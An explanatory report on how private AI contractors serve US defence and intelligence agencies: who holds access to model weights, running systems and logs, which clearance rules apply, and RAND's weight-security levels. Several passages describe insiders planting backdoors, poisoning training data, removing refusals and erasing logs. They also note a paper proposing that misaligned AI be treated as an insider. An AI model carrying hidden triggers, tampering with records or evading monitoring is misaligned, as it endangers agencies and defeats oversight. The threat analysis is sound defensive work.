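# Contractors who run AI models for defence and intelligence agencies, and the risk from insiders

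## Who runs AI models for defence and intelligence agencies

Defence and intelligence agencies use large AI models to summarise reports, search archives, draft plans, look for weaknesses in software and, increasingly, support operations. US agencies get most of these models from private companies. One company trains the model, another may supply the computers it runs on, and another may connect it to the agency's files. Some employees of these companies have access to the model that the agency's own analysts lack. They may be able to copy it, change how it behaves, or read and erase the record of what people asked it. The insider risk is the chance that one of them harms the agency by doing so, deliberately or by mistake.

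Any private company that works on an AI system for an agency is a contractor. The developer trains the model, the host provides the computers or cloud it runs on, and the integrator connects it to the agency's data and software. One company can fill more than one role. Google, for instance, trains the Gemini models and sells them to the Pentagon through its cloud business.

In 2012 the US National Insider Threat Task Force, which sets minimum standards for federal agencies, defined the insider threat as harm to the country's security by a person with authorised access, whether that person acts "wittingly or unwittingly". *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix et al., 2026) compares this definition with later ones from the Defense Department and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. None of them requires malice, so an administrator who carelessly leaves a classified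 folder open to the wrong users is an insider threat, as is one who sells it. The definitions cover cleared contractors as well as government employees, and the contractor's own networks and information as well as government property. They can also cover a person's "special understanding" of how an organisation works, such as the knowledge an engineer keeps after leaving.

Pistillo and colleagues collected these definitions to argue that agencies should treat AI models as possible insiders, because most of the official texts refer only to people. That problem is separate from the one contractors' staff pose, although the two overlap when a person has tampered with a model.

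### From the training cluster to the analyst's screen

Anthropic's Claude models are the easiest to follow along the whole chain, because Anthropic spent much of 2026 in court against the Pentagon and described its arrangements there. The example is partly out of date. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work to other suppliers by September 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

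The developer first trains the model on its own computers. Its staff gather training data, write the training code and run it on large clusters of chips, saving intermediate copies of the model as they go. Training produces a set of numbers called the model weights. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) describes a version of Claude that the company fine-tuned (gave extra training on a narrower task) for government customers to use on classified networks. Anthropic built its "Claude Gov" models on feedback from national-security agencies, and made them less likely to refuse when a user gives them classified documents.

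At this stage the developer's employees have access to everything, and the agency to almost nothing. Government vetting is probably also weakest at this stage. Anthropic wrote of security clearances (government permission to receive classified information) for the staff who "perform classified work". That must be a smaller group than everyone who helps to train Claude. An engineer who cleans ordinary web text a year before a government version exists does no classified work and would have no obvious reason to hold a clearance.

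Anthropic told a federal appeals court in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) that the government puts every model through several layers of testing and approval before deploying it. AI News' *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026) quoted a statement by Ramasamy, writing for Anthropic, that the company could supply an update only with the approval of both the government and the cloud provider, Amazon Web Services (AWS). These approvals are only as reliable as the tests behind them, because reviewers can't read billions of weights line by line as they might read a program, and they learn only how the model behaves on the questions they thought to ask.

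The host's staff take over once the file has arrived. In November 2024 Anthropic and Palantir, a data-analysis company, announced that American defence and intelligence agencies could use Claude inside Palantir's AI platform. The model ran through an Amazon service for operating AI models, in an environment that Palantir had got accredited at Impact Level 6 and that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, supported. Impact Levels are the Pentagon's grades for cloud systems. Level 5 covers sensitive but unclassified data, and Level 6 covers information up to "secret", one step below top secret, according to *Anthropic teams up with Palantir and AWS to sell AI*. Palantir was therefore the integrator and partly the host. The administrators of such an environment have privileged access, meaning they can change systems, permissions or records that ordinary users cannot. They can reach the stored weights,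 the machines and the accounts unless encryption or an approval rule stops them.

The integrator's work is the least visible part of the chain and the closest to the agency's secrets. German (2026), in *These startups are racing to make AI safe*, gives the example of an imaginary analyst covering Iraq who types a question into a chat window, asking for the latest count of American warships in the Persian Gulf. The software first searches a private library of classified reports, indexed by both meaning and keyword, for relevant passages. It sends these with her question to a commercial model on secure servers, which uses them to write an answer. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. It appeals to intelligence agencies because the model can use classified information in an answer without having been trained on it.

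The method also preserves the rule that people see only what their work requires. The Iraq analyst gets no answer about human sources in China, because her library holds no such reports. But companies do much of the work of filling the libraries and deciding who may search them. In German's account, the firm Unstructured converts agencies' untidy files, including classified formats, into searchable form. Arize tests and monitors the finished systems, and Ask Sage sells the interface that users see. An integrator's administrator who can edit a library's permissions can let people search reports that their work doesn't require.

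The agency is at the end of the chain. Its officials issue accounts and approve uses, and its analysts ask the model questions. An ordinary analyst cannot open the weights, switch off a filter or edit a log.

Anthropic told the court that once Claude was running on a partner's platform, it had no continuing access to the model, could not see how the department used it, and could influence it "only prior to operational deployment". AI News quoted Ramasamy as saying that Anthropic had no remote off-switch and that its staff could not log in during an operation or see what military users typed. These statements deserve some caution because Anthropic's case depended on having no such access, but they fit the architecture that Anthropic and Palantir had announced sixteen months before the lawsuit. If they are accurate, a rogue employee at Anthropic would have had to act during training or through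 an update, and the insider risk in the daily running of the system came from staff at Palantir, AWS and the agency.

### What an insider could copy, alter or delete

The weights are the most portable part of the system. Anyone who copies the files gets the product of the whole training effort, and can run or modify the model without the developer's consent, for example by training it to stop refusing requests. Alteration would be harder to notice than copying. Someone with permission to replace the files could install a version with a backdoor, so that the model gives normal answers until a chosen trigger activates hidden behaviour. Deleting the weights probably does the least lasting damage, provided that another copy exists, although a replacement may take a while to reach an isolated network.

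The training pipeline consists of the data, code, computers and intermediate copies that developers use to make or update a model. The best-known way to alter it is data poisoning, which means planting material in the training data to change what the model learns. An employee could also destroy intermediate copies or hold back a corrected version. Someone who copied the training data would gain little from public web text but much more from agency documents. A model trained on secret files may also repeat them to a user who prompts it in the right way, and in that case anyone who copied the weights would obtain some of the secrets too. Pistillo and colleagues cited an indication that developers have already used Defense Department data in fine-tuning, and German noted the criticism that followed a report of Pentagon discussions about training models on secret data.

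The running system consists of the model loaded on the host's machines, filters, document libraries, user accounts, and the standing instructions that the software adds to each question. An insider might copy questions and documents as they pass through the system. An insider could also change the answers without altering the model, by changing which reports the search returns. An insider who controls the machines can switch the service off. The Pentagon alleged that Anthropic could do this in the middle of an operation, which Anthropic denied.

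Logs record what users asked, what the model answered and what administrators did. A stolen log would show a foreign service what an agency is interested in and what it does not yet know, which may be as damaging as losing the documents. Deleting or falsifying logs hides the other harms. German reported that secure systems often erase questions and answers when a session ends, so that classified material does not stay in memory. But unless someone keeps a separate, protected record, this leaves an investigator with very little to examine.

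### Three ways to deploy a model

In the simplest arrangement, the agency gets accounts on a commercial cloud, usually in a section reserved for government customers, and the cloud provider keeps the machines. In the summer of 2024, for example, Anthropic made some Claude models available on GovCloud, the AWS service for US government work.

For classified work, the model moves into a separate cloud that a contractor runs on the government's secret networks. The developer's role after that varies considerably between deals. Anthropic, as above, described its role as ending at delivery. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, described a continuing role in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. OpenAI would deploy only through a cloud and would run its own "safety stack", including classifiers, which are smaller programs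 that screen a model's inputs and outputs. OpenAI said this would let it check independently that nobody was using its models for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons.

The difference matters considerably for insider risk. A developer that runs and updates filters on a working classified system has some live control over that system, as do the employees who operate the filters. A corrupt or careless employee could block legitimate requests or let forbidden ones through, and perhaps read traffic that the filters inspect. Anthropic told the court that it could not see or operate any classifier or monitoring tool in the department's deployments. Each company had a motive to describe itself as it did. Anthropic was answering a charge that it could interfere with military operations, while OpenAI was answering critics who feared that it had given up control over how the military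 would use its models. Neither published the technical details an outsider would need to check its account.

An agency can also run a model on its own machines, with no connection to outside networks. This suits open-weight models, whose developers publish the files for others to download. *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts* described how Meta made its Llama models available for defence work in 2024 through partners such as Lockheed Martin, Booz Allen and Palantir, and how another partner, Scale AI, fine-tuned Llama 3 into "Defense Llama" for tasks such as planning military operations. Once such a copy is on an isolated network, the developer has no access to it. The original weights are public, so there is no reason to steal them, but the fine-tuned version could be very valuable. In its 2026 agreement, OpenAI ruled out a related arrangement, in which its models would run on "edge" devices,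 meaning hardware in the field.

The table shows who would normally hold privileged access in each case. It is based on how such systems work, and a contract can restrict the access listed in any entry. Few outsiders know what the contracts provide. Senator Warren's office complained in its July *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) that the Pentagon had released no meaningful information about the contractual guardrails on its AI tools.

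| Arrangement | Weights | Running system | Logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial cloud | Developer and host | Host, often with the developer | Host; agency for its own accounts |
| Classified cloud run by a contractor | Developer until delivery, then host | Host and integrator; developer too if it runs the filters | Host, integrator and agency |
| Agency's own disconnected machines | Agency, and integrator staff on site | Agency, and integrator staff on site | Agency, and integrator staff on site |

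In the lower rows of the table, the developer is no longer involved, but other contractors still are. Even on an isolated network, an agency will probably need company engineers to install and repair the system, and they need administrator accounts to do this work.

### The American deployments, 2024 to 2026

A November 2024 arrangement between Anthropic, Palantir and AWS brought Claude into classified environments. As late as March 2026, Claude was reportedly the only frontier model (one of the most capable general models) on the Pentagon's classified systems.

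On 14 July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or CDAO (2025), announced direct contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. The ceiling is the most the government may spend, and actual orders can be much smaller. Anthropic described its award as an agreement to work out possible uses and eventually design a prototype. Kelly (2025), an executive at Google's public-sector business, similarly described the Google award as support for the office. The CDAO release also mentioned that models were already reaching military users by other routes, including an Army workspace built on Ask Sage, the data platform Advana and Palantir's Maven Smart System. Each route adds an integrator to the companies with some access.

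In December 2025 the department launched GenAI.mil, a portal meant to offer commercial models to more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Google's Gemini was the first model on it. OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok followed on 31 August 2026, according to Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*. All three are cleared for Impact Level 5, so the portal handles sensitive material but nothing classified. It had 1.3 million users after five months, according to the War Department's press release *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, and almost 1.7 million by the start of July 2026, according to Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*. The logs alone would be a valuable target, since unclassified questions from well over a million defence personnel can reveal a lot when read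 together.

Classified work opened to more suppliers in the spring of 2026. OpenAI reached its agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February. Wording added on 2 March excluded the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, which would need a new agreement. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies to put AI on its classified networks: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX, which by then owned xAI. It added Oracle a few hours later (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI*, 2026).

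The agreements cover networks at Impact Level 6 and at Impact Level 7, a higher grade that the announcement did not define. The War Department called all eight "frontier artificial intelligence companies", which obscures their different roles. OpenAI develops models, Oracle mainly hosts them, and Google and Microsoft could do either or both. The announcement did not specify which company would run whose model, so readers cannot tell from it whose employees will hold administrator accounts on the secret networks.

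Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, has defended the move to several suppliers, Vincent reported. He argued that relying on one model was a mistake, whatever one thinks of the quarrel with Anthropic, because the best model changes from month to month. Having several suppliers also helps with one kind of insider harm, since users can switch to another model if somebody at one company withholds or disables theirs. But each new supplier adds people who could copy or tamper with a model, and an agency that uses four models has four training pipelines to worry about.

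### Company staff who work beside the customer

Developers have begun to place their own staff with the agencies. OpenAI promised "cleared forward-deployed OpenAI engineers" to help the government, with cleared safety and alignment researchers "in the loop". A forward-deployed engineer works with the customer, often on its premises, to fit the product to its needs. OpenAI presented these employees as a safeguard because they could notice forbidden uses and help improve the system over time.

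Anthropic has published less about staff on site, but it told the court that the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency had granted it Top Secret facility and personnel clearances after 18 months of vetting. In 2024, Anthropic also worked with the Department of Energy to evaluate a model in a Top Secret environment, and it says it was the first frontier developer to do so.

These employees are useful to both the developer and the agency, which probably could not run a system this new without them. They also clearly meet the official definitions of contractor insiders. They may have the developer's knowledge of the model and the agency's knowledge of the mission, and they work for a company whose interests can differ from the government's. OpenAI's announcement did not give their number or list the systems they may log in to. Congress may ask for that kind of detail. In October, Vincent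 (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, described a bill that would require large AI contractors to tell the Pentagon who has access to their model weights and training.

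## The clearance and security rules that bind contractors

Before a developer's engineer can work with secret material alongside an agency's analysts, the US government must clear both the company and the engineer. The company needs a facility clearance, which allows it to hold or work with classified information, and the engineer needs a personal security clearance. Most defence contractors get both from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA). Because the system is designed to protect classified information, it covers nearly everyone who has access to that information but very few of the people who build a model before an agency buys it.

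### Clearing the company

A company needs a government agency or an already cleared contractor to sponsor it for a facility clearance; it can't apply itself. Jones notes in *Getting a Facility Clearance* that until the company has a sponsor, none of its employees may access classified information. DCSA handles roughly 1,500 to 1,700 packages a year and returns about two-thirds of them as incomplete.

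Once DCSA accepts the sponsorship, the company has 20 days to submit its forms, according to Cooley GO's *Facility Security Clearance Basics*, a law firm's primer. A DCSA representative checks the forms and holds an orientation meeting. The company must also name a senior manager who remains accountable for the whole operation, a facility security officer, and an official who runs the insider-threat programme. All of them need clearances at the same level as the company's, under the federal regulation eCFR *§ 117.7 Procedures*. Other directors and large shareholders can stay uncleared if DCSA agrees and the board formally excludes them from classified material.

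DCSA then looks at who abroad could put pressure on the company. The company fills in a form about its foreign owners, directors, lenders and contracts. If the answers show foreign ownership, control or influence, a specialist contacts the company within a week, and again within 30 days of receiving the last document, according to DCSA's *Mitigation Process*. DCSA and the company then negotiate a remedy. In the strictest cases, cleared American citizens vote in the foreign owner's place.

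One question on the form asks about any agreement with a foreign person. Jane Dinkel, an industry member of NISPPAC, an advisory committee of officials and cleared companies, complained that companies spend months gathering details of irrelevant commercial deals to answer it (NISPPAC, 2026). A large AI developer with investors and business customers in dozens of countries will have more such deals than a maker of aircraft parts. The review can uncover a foreign state's shareholding, but not an employee whom a foreign intelligence service has approached.

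DCSA publishes no overall processing time, but it took 18 months to process Anthropic. Buildings and computers need approval too. Christopher Stolkey, another industry member, told the March 2026 meeting that accrediting a facility takes 12 to 18 months. Contractors then had about 4,550 classified computer systems, and DCSA took 64 days on average to authorise one. Congress has set up a pilot that lets small contractors and universities do secret and top-secret work on a provider's systems instead of building their own. This saves a lot of money but gives another company's administrators a way to access the data.

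Some companies put all their government work in a separate subsidiary so that the restrictions apply only to that part of the business. Cooley GO recommends considering this early. This may be sensible for an AI developer, but it can leave the people who train the model in a different legal entity from the one that holds the clearance.

### Clearing the employee

A company can put an employee forward for a clearance only if the work requires access to classified information. The employee fills in a long questionnaire on past homes and jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and arrests. Investigators check the answers against records and interview people where necessary. Officials called adjudicators then decide whether the person is an acceptable risk. In September 2026 ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers, published DCSA's latest average processing times for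 contractors' employees.

| Phase | Secret (days) | Top Secret (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 21 | 20 |
| Investigation | 59 | 97 |
| Adjudication | 117 | 126 |
| Total | 197 | 243 |

Adjudicators now take longer to judge a finished file than investigators take to compile it. Donna McLeod of DCSA said at the March meeting that this was because investigators had worked through their backlog so fast that many cases reached the adjudicators at once, leaving 3,000 top-secret and 9,000 secret cases waiting. The averages look worse than older ones partly because DCSA used to report only the fastest 90% of cases and now counts them all. Government-wide figures need even more caution, because GAO, the audit office that works for Congress, found the intelligence director's data on clearance times too unreliable for proper oversight.

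The number of unfinished investigations fell from 725,000 in April 2018 to about 100,000 in January 2026, according to Overbaugh (2026), *Statement by Deputy Under Secretary of War for Intelligence and Security*. By the summer it was growing again. The Performance Accountability Council, the interagency body that oversees vetting reform, reported over 152,000 for the quarter to June in its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026), but 121,000 in a chart in its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). The lower figure may leave out follow-up investigations of people who already hold clearances. These rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in the quarter, and omitting them would explain most of the gap.

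Many people start work well before the process ends. Overbaugh, then DCSA's acting director, told Congress that the agency was expanding interim Secret clearances, which automated rules grant to eligible applicants while the full investigation continues. The Performance Accountability Council estimates that about 80% of new workers across the government don't have to wait for a final decision, though only about half of agencies had supplied data. An administrator with an interim clearance could therefore work on a secret system for months before the investigation is complete. Agencies have reason to accept that risk when the alternative is leaving a job unfilled for half a year.

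DCSA also uses AI in background checks. *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes an official who in June 2026 described using AI to make "these little tiny decisions" and then bring the result to a human. The headline's claim probably applies to particular tasks, since the average secret case still took 197 days three months later. Another DCSA service, eVetting, decides simpler cases automatically, so agencies don't have to review them manually. By June, 39 agencies used it, against a target of 68.

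Perry Russell-Hunter, who directs the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals, told the March meeting that 98% of applications and reinvestigations end favourably. Vetting therefore removes few people directly. Some of its value presumably comes from deterring applicants who know what an investigator would find.

A clearance alone doesn't entitle anyone to see classified information. eCFR's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), the first part of the industrial security rule, also requires an authorised person to sign a non-disclosure agreement and have a need to know the information. Need to know is harder to apply to an AI system than to a filing cabinet, because the administrator who repairs an agency's document library may be able to open every report in it without needing any of them.

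### Watching people who already hold clearances

Until recently, people with clearances went through a full reinvestigation every few years. DCSA stopped offering these at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions, and now relies on continuous vetting. Computers check criminal, financial and other records and alert security staff when something turns up. DCSA is also enrolling contractors' employees in Rap Back, an FBI service that reports new arrests of people whose fingerprints are on file.

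*Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) reports that about 948,000 contractor employees were enrolled in the system in September. ClearanceJobs gave 984,000 from the same DCSA presentation, so one of the two reports probably swapped two digits. By either count, contractors are about a quarter of everyone enrolled.

The checks produce more information than DCSA can quickly resolve. LaToya Coleman of the contractor ManTech told officials that open alerts were stopping employees from moving to new programmes, and asked how long a case should take. DCSA could not yet say, because it was still collecting the data. The Department of Homeland Security handled more than 500,000 alerts in one quarter, took 13 days on average to review them, and classed 2% as high-risk. ClearanceJobs reported that some people with unresolved DCSA cases are still working in trusted positions,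 so the delay also leaves some real risks in place.

Record checks detect some kinds of insider better than others. They may reveal an engineer's gambling debts or an arrest, but an engineer who decides to copy a model for political reasons, or out of loyalty to a friend at a rival company, may have nothing relevant in those records.

### What a contractor's insider-threat programme must do

Companies' insider-threat programmes are supposed to catch some of what the record checks miss. These are standing arrangements for preventing, detecting and handling harm by insiders. In 2011, after the WikiLeaks disclosures, President Obama's *Executive Order 13587* required agencies that use classified networks to run such programmes. Each agency also had to appoint a senior official for classified information sharing and assess its own compliance, according to a White House summary.

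The task force's 2012 minimum standards added monitoring of user activity on classified government networks. Contractors became subject to a version of these standards in May 2016. DCSA began checking compliance that December, according to its *Insider Threat*.

The contractor's senior official must be an American citizen, an employee and a senior figure in the company, according to *Insider Threat Program for Licensees*, the NRC's explanation of the same rule for the nuclear companies it supervises. The official can run one programme for a whole corporate family, but each cleared company in the family must appoint that person separately. The official must also be able to combine information from different parts of the business. A request to work odd hours, a failed login and a dispute with a manager may seem insignificant to the three departments that know about them, but more significant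 to someone who sees all three.

Cleared employees receive training when they start and refreshers afterwards. The contractors' working group has designed a one-hour course, which DCSA accepts in place of its own five-hour course. The company must monitor user activity on every classified computer system and tell the government about signs of an insider threat. It must also report "adverse information", which includes anything that casts doubt on a cleared employee's integrity or ability to protect secrets.

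The company inspects its own arrangements, including the insider-threat programme, at least once a year, and its senior manager certifies in writing that it has done so. eCFR's *§ 2004.24 Insider threat program* makes the supervising government agency responsible for checking whether contractors implement the programme. DCSA carried out over 4,600 security reviews in fiscal 2025 and documented over 800 violations, according to GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026).

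Agencies and contractors don't always share information with each other. Coleman complained in March that a policy on sharing insider-threat information had been in development for more than three years. An official from the intelligence director's office replied that it was awaiting the director's signature. The gap matters most for contractor staff who work on an agency's premises, because their employer has their personnel file while the agency has the record of what they did on its network.

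For AI companies, the larger limitation is that the industrial security rule requires monitoring only on classified systems and training only for cleared employees. Developers ordinarily train general-purpose models on unclassified clusters, staffed mostly by people without clearances. A careful developer will log who copies the weights there, if only to protect its business, but the rule doesn't require it to.

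### Cloud staff, by level of data

Sensitive unclassified information also falls outside the industrial security rule, although DCSA may check how a contractor handles it while reviewing a classified contract. This excludes much military AI from the rule, including everything on the GenAI.mil portal. For cloud providers, the Pentagon's Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide partly fills this gap by restricting who may run the machines. The table summarises the 2022 edition.

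| Impact Level | Data | Conditions for the provider's staff |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Public or low-sensitivity | Basic background check |
| 4 | Controlled unclassified | US persons; background investigation, deeper for the most powerful administrators |
| 5 | More sensitive unclassified data and unclassified national security systems | As for Level 4 |
| 6 | Up to secret | US citizens with a Secret clearance and a deeper investigation |

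A "US person" can be a citizen or a permanent resident. The deeper investigation at Levels 4 and 5 was the one the government then used for top-secret clearances, but the administrator did not receive a clearance from it. Someone who maintains the servers behind an unclassified chatbot may therefore have faced closer scrutiny than anyone who trained the chatbot. The Pentagon's May 2026 agreements also cover Level 7, which did not exist in the 2022 edition.

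### How the rules apply to five jobs

A pretraining engineer runs the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of mostly ordinary text. The industrial security rule defines access as "the ability and opportunity to gain knowledge of classified information", and this engineer has neither. So the government doesn't investigate the engineer or check their records afterwards, even if the company holds a top-secret facility clearance. The company's senior manager does need a clearance, though they may never open a weights file.

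The insider-threat programme might cover slightly more people. The rule requires a cleared company to gather relevant information about potential insiders, and doesn't expressly limit this to cleared staff. A company that interpreted this broadly could include its training teams. But "adverse information" in the rule concerns only cleared employees, and if the developer has put its government work in a subsidiary, the engineer may not work for the company the rule covers.

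This gap exists because the rule is meant to stop people from learning secrets and passing them on. An engineer can plant a backdoor during pretraining without learning any secret, and the agency itself later moves the altered model onto the secret network. Testing might catch the backdoor, but none of the personnel checks would have applied to the engineer.

If the developer later fine-tunes the model on classified documents, everyone who handles those documents needs a clearance, and the company must monitor the system that holds them. The rule still doesn't cover the engineers who did the original training.

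The security rules for a data labeller, who writes or grades example answers, depend on the data. A labeller who ranks answers to cooking questions comes under no defence security rule, and may work for a subcontractor that has never heard of the agency. If the material is controlled unclassified defence data, the company will normally have to follow a separate federal standard, NIST Special Publication 800-171. It requires the company to screen people before giving them access to the systems involved, and to train them to recognise signs of an insider threat. The employer does this screening, which is much lighter than a government investigation. A labeller who marks vehicles in secret drone footage needs a clearance, like anybody else who works with secret material.

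The rules cover cloud administrators well on the government side. At Impact Level 6, administrators must be citizens and hold a clearance, and the system must be monitored. Level 5 still requires a background investigation, but continuous vetting and the contractor's insider-threat duties don't automatically apply because the data is unclassified. Protection is weakest in the ordinary commercial cloud, where the developer may have trained the model and may still store the master copy of its weights. An administrator there could be subject to none of these defence rules, even while working for the same cloud provider as a cleared colleague.

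The rules cover an integrator's on-site engineer more fully than any of the other four. The engineer must have a clearance and a need to know, undergo continuous vetting, and follow the security procedures of the base or agency where the work takes place. The agency can also monitor the engineer's account. But these engineers may not always work on site. At the March meeting, the industry member Leonard Moss warned that contractors who work inside agencies increasingly use approved portable kits to reach the Pentagon's secret network from home. He wanted permission to move the kits into accredited company buildings, where the employer could oversee their use.

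Support technicians abroad are usually foreign nationals, so they can't administer defence systems at Level 4 or above and normally can't get a clearance. But a cloud provider can have an American "escort" type in commands that a foreign technician supplies. The US government vets the escort, who may not understand the commands, but not the technician who wrote them. The Pentagon barred staff in China from such work in 2025, after ProPublica reported that Microsoft had used them. Technicians in friendlier countries may still be able to take part under supervision.

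One remedy would be to require a clearance for everyone who trains a model that an agency might use. This would be slow, because the average Top Secret case takes eight months. It would also be very disruptive, because American AI laboratories employ many non-citizens, whom the government rarely clears. A developer would have to start clearing staff before it knew whether any agency would buy the model. Since 98% of cases end favourably, the requirement might exclude almost nobody except non-citizens.

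INSA's *Countering Insider Theft of National Security Technology* (2025) asked the government for a less drastic measure, a document like the industrial security rule but for uncleared organisations, with an inspection checklist. INSA, an association of intelligence officials and contractors, noted that the insider-threat rules cover classified settings, while companies and universities develop much of the important technology elsewhere. It had mainly small firms and universities in mind, since large companies can often afford their own programmes. Frontier AI developers can certainly afford them. A voluntary document would still leave an agency without the right to inspect, which is why some in Congress want binding duties for AI contractors.

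### Britain and Australia

British vetting works in much the same way for suppliers. Individuals need an employer or department to sponsor them. Ordinary government work requires the Baseline Personnel Security Standard, a check of identity, right to work, employment history and criminal record. A Security Check covers regular access to secret material, and Developed Vetting covers frequent access to top-secret material. A company that holds secret material on its own premises also needs a facility clearance.

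The published grounds for a Security Check are broader than the American definition of access. They include people whose posts don't give them secret access but who could, directly or indirectly, do as much damage as those whose posts do. A department could plausibly apply this to an engineer who controls the weights of a model on a secret network. The department would need a contract requiring the supplier to cooperate, and the engineer would usually need to have lived in Britain for several years.

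Australia runs a Defence Industry Security Program with four levels of membership, from official information up to top secret. Since reforms in 2019, a company can apply without first winning a Defence contract, whereas an American company must wait for a sponsor. Members appoint a chief security officer and must screen their own staff, even at the entry level. A separate government agency handles clearances, which normally require Australian citizenship. An AI developer that joined early could therefore have basic screening in place before it sold anything to the military. The program has little effect on developers in California, however. When a British or Australian ministry buys an American model, it depends mostly on the developer's own hiring and security practices to manage the risk from the people who trained the model.

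## Threat analyses of stolen model weights

An agency that buys a commercial model depends on how well the developer guards the weights, because the security rules for contractors barely cover the computers on which developers train models. Google and Anthropic both refer to a scale of protection from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024) for policymakers and AI companies' security teams. The report examines how someone could steal, copy or imitate the weights of a leading model, and what would stop them. It excludes data poisoning and attacks that disrupt the service, so it largely leaves out insiders who alter a model without stealing it.

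### How RAND built its scale

RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at leading AI companies, eight of them in security. Six handled information security for the government's national-security agencies, six came from the security industry, four were independent AI experts who had worked at leading developers, and two specialised in insider threats. Using the experts' input and a review of published cases, the team listed 38 ways to get at model weights. It included a method if someone had demonstrably used it against a real system, and added a few newer or secret methods based on what the experts said.

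The methods of stealing model weights fall into nine groups. Four cover conventional hacking: running unauthorised code, stealing or guessing credentials, breaking the access controls, and bypassing them, for instance by finding a less secure copy. The other five are attacks specific to AI; eavesdropping and other unusual routes into closed systems; physical intrusion; compromised suppliers; and human intelligence, which includes bribery, extortion and training a spy to apply for a job.

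The experts estimated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each method against an ordinary technology company. RAND then sent the estimates back to the experts for comment and held workshops to debate them. Most experts commented on only a minority of the methods, and some gave opinions instead of numbers, so each score is the researchers' judgement of where opinion centred. Opinions varied little on conventional hacking but widely on bribery, break-ins and compromised suppliers, which are closer to the insider problem. The experts still agreed that insiders were a serious risk and that countering them deserved a lot of effort.

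RAND then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers that each should withstand. It placed each protective measure at the lowest level where attackers could plausibly use the method that the measure blocks. Each level also includes all the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers | Rough scale of one operation | Main additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Access controls, access logs, multifactor login |
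| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights only on servers, managed encryption keys, outside testing |
| SL3 | Criminal groups, industrial spies, insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million | Few central copies, restricted interfaces, two-person approval, insider-threat programme |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Physically separate storage, hardware limits on output, protected chips |
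| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, years, $1 billion | Fully isolated network or special tamper-proof devices, nobody alone with the system |

RAND offers the measures to help companies calibrate their defences and says they are not a compliance standard. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5, and that some of the measures it requires might take five years to develop.

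### Where insiders fit

SL3 is the first security level that addresses insiders. RAND warns that insiders are among the biggest risks to a company that has only reached SL2. At that level, researchers may still copy weights to another server if the copy has the same protections.

At SL3, even authorised staff can no longer read the weights file directly. RAND gives companies three ways to let staff work with the weights. Staff can use software that runs or fine-tunes the model but is hard to misuse for extracting it. They can run any code in an environment that limits how much data leaves. Or they can work freely on an isolated network, in a room where guards keep out phones and storage devices. RAND would let at most 100 people use the output-limited environment, 50 use the isolated network, and 20 make copies.

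An SL3 company also runs background checks on all its employees and screens those with access to the weights every six months. The company's own programme would therefore cover a pretraining engineer, who falls outside the industrial security rule. Private screening may not match a government investigation, however, because a company can't consult intelligence files.

RAND put insiders in the same class as criminal gangs because defending against either costs about the same. An insider has much less money and expertise than a gang but starts with access. That description fits a disgruntled employee reasonably well, but an employee who works for a foreign intelligence service has both access and the service's resources. RAND describes how such a service can hide its identity and pose as an ally. An employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast might copy a file for a supposed campaign to slow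 it down, without knowing that the file is going to a foreign intelligence service.

Most of the measures against recruited insiders come at SL4. They include a reliability programme modelled on the Pentagon's checks of people who handle nuclear weapons, with help from counterintelligence agencies if possible. A company at SL3 can therefore correctly claim to protect its weights against insiders while still being vulnerable to recruited ones, the kind that worries an intelligence agency most.

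### Where Google and Anthropic place themselves

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends minimum security levels for the whole industry, based on what a model can do. For models that could give serious help with cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, or biological and similar weapons, it recommends "Security Level 2+", which adds measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals to RAND's SL2 baseline. These include measures such as a dedicated insider-risk team, background checks for people with sensitive access, and reviews of training data for tampering. Google recommends Level 3 for a model that has substantially sped up AI development, and Level 4 for one that could replace any of Google's own teams of AI researchers at similar cost.

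These are recommendations. Google says its security may often exceed them but doesn't state which level it has reached. It adopts RAND's goals without committing to RAND's specific measures, and it may accept weaker security than it recommends if other companies protect similar models no better. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the document, welcomed the new 2+ level but criticised the framework's reliance on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

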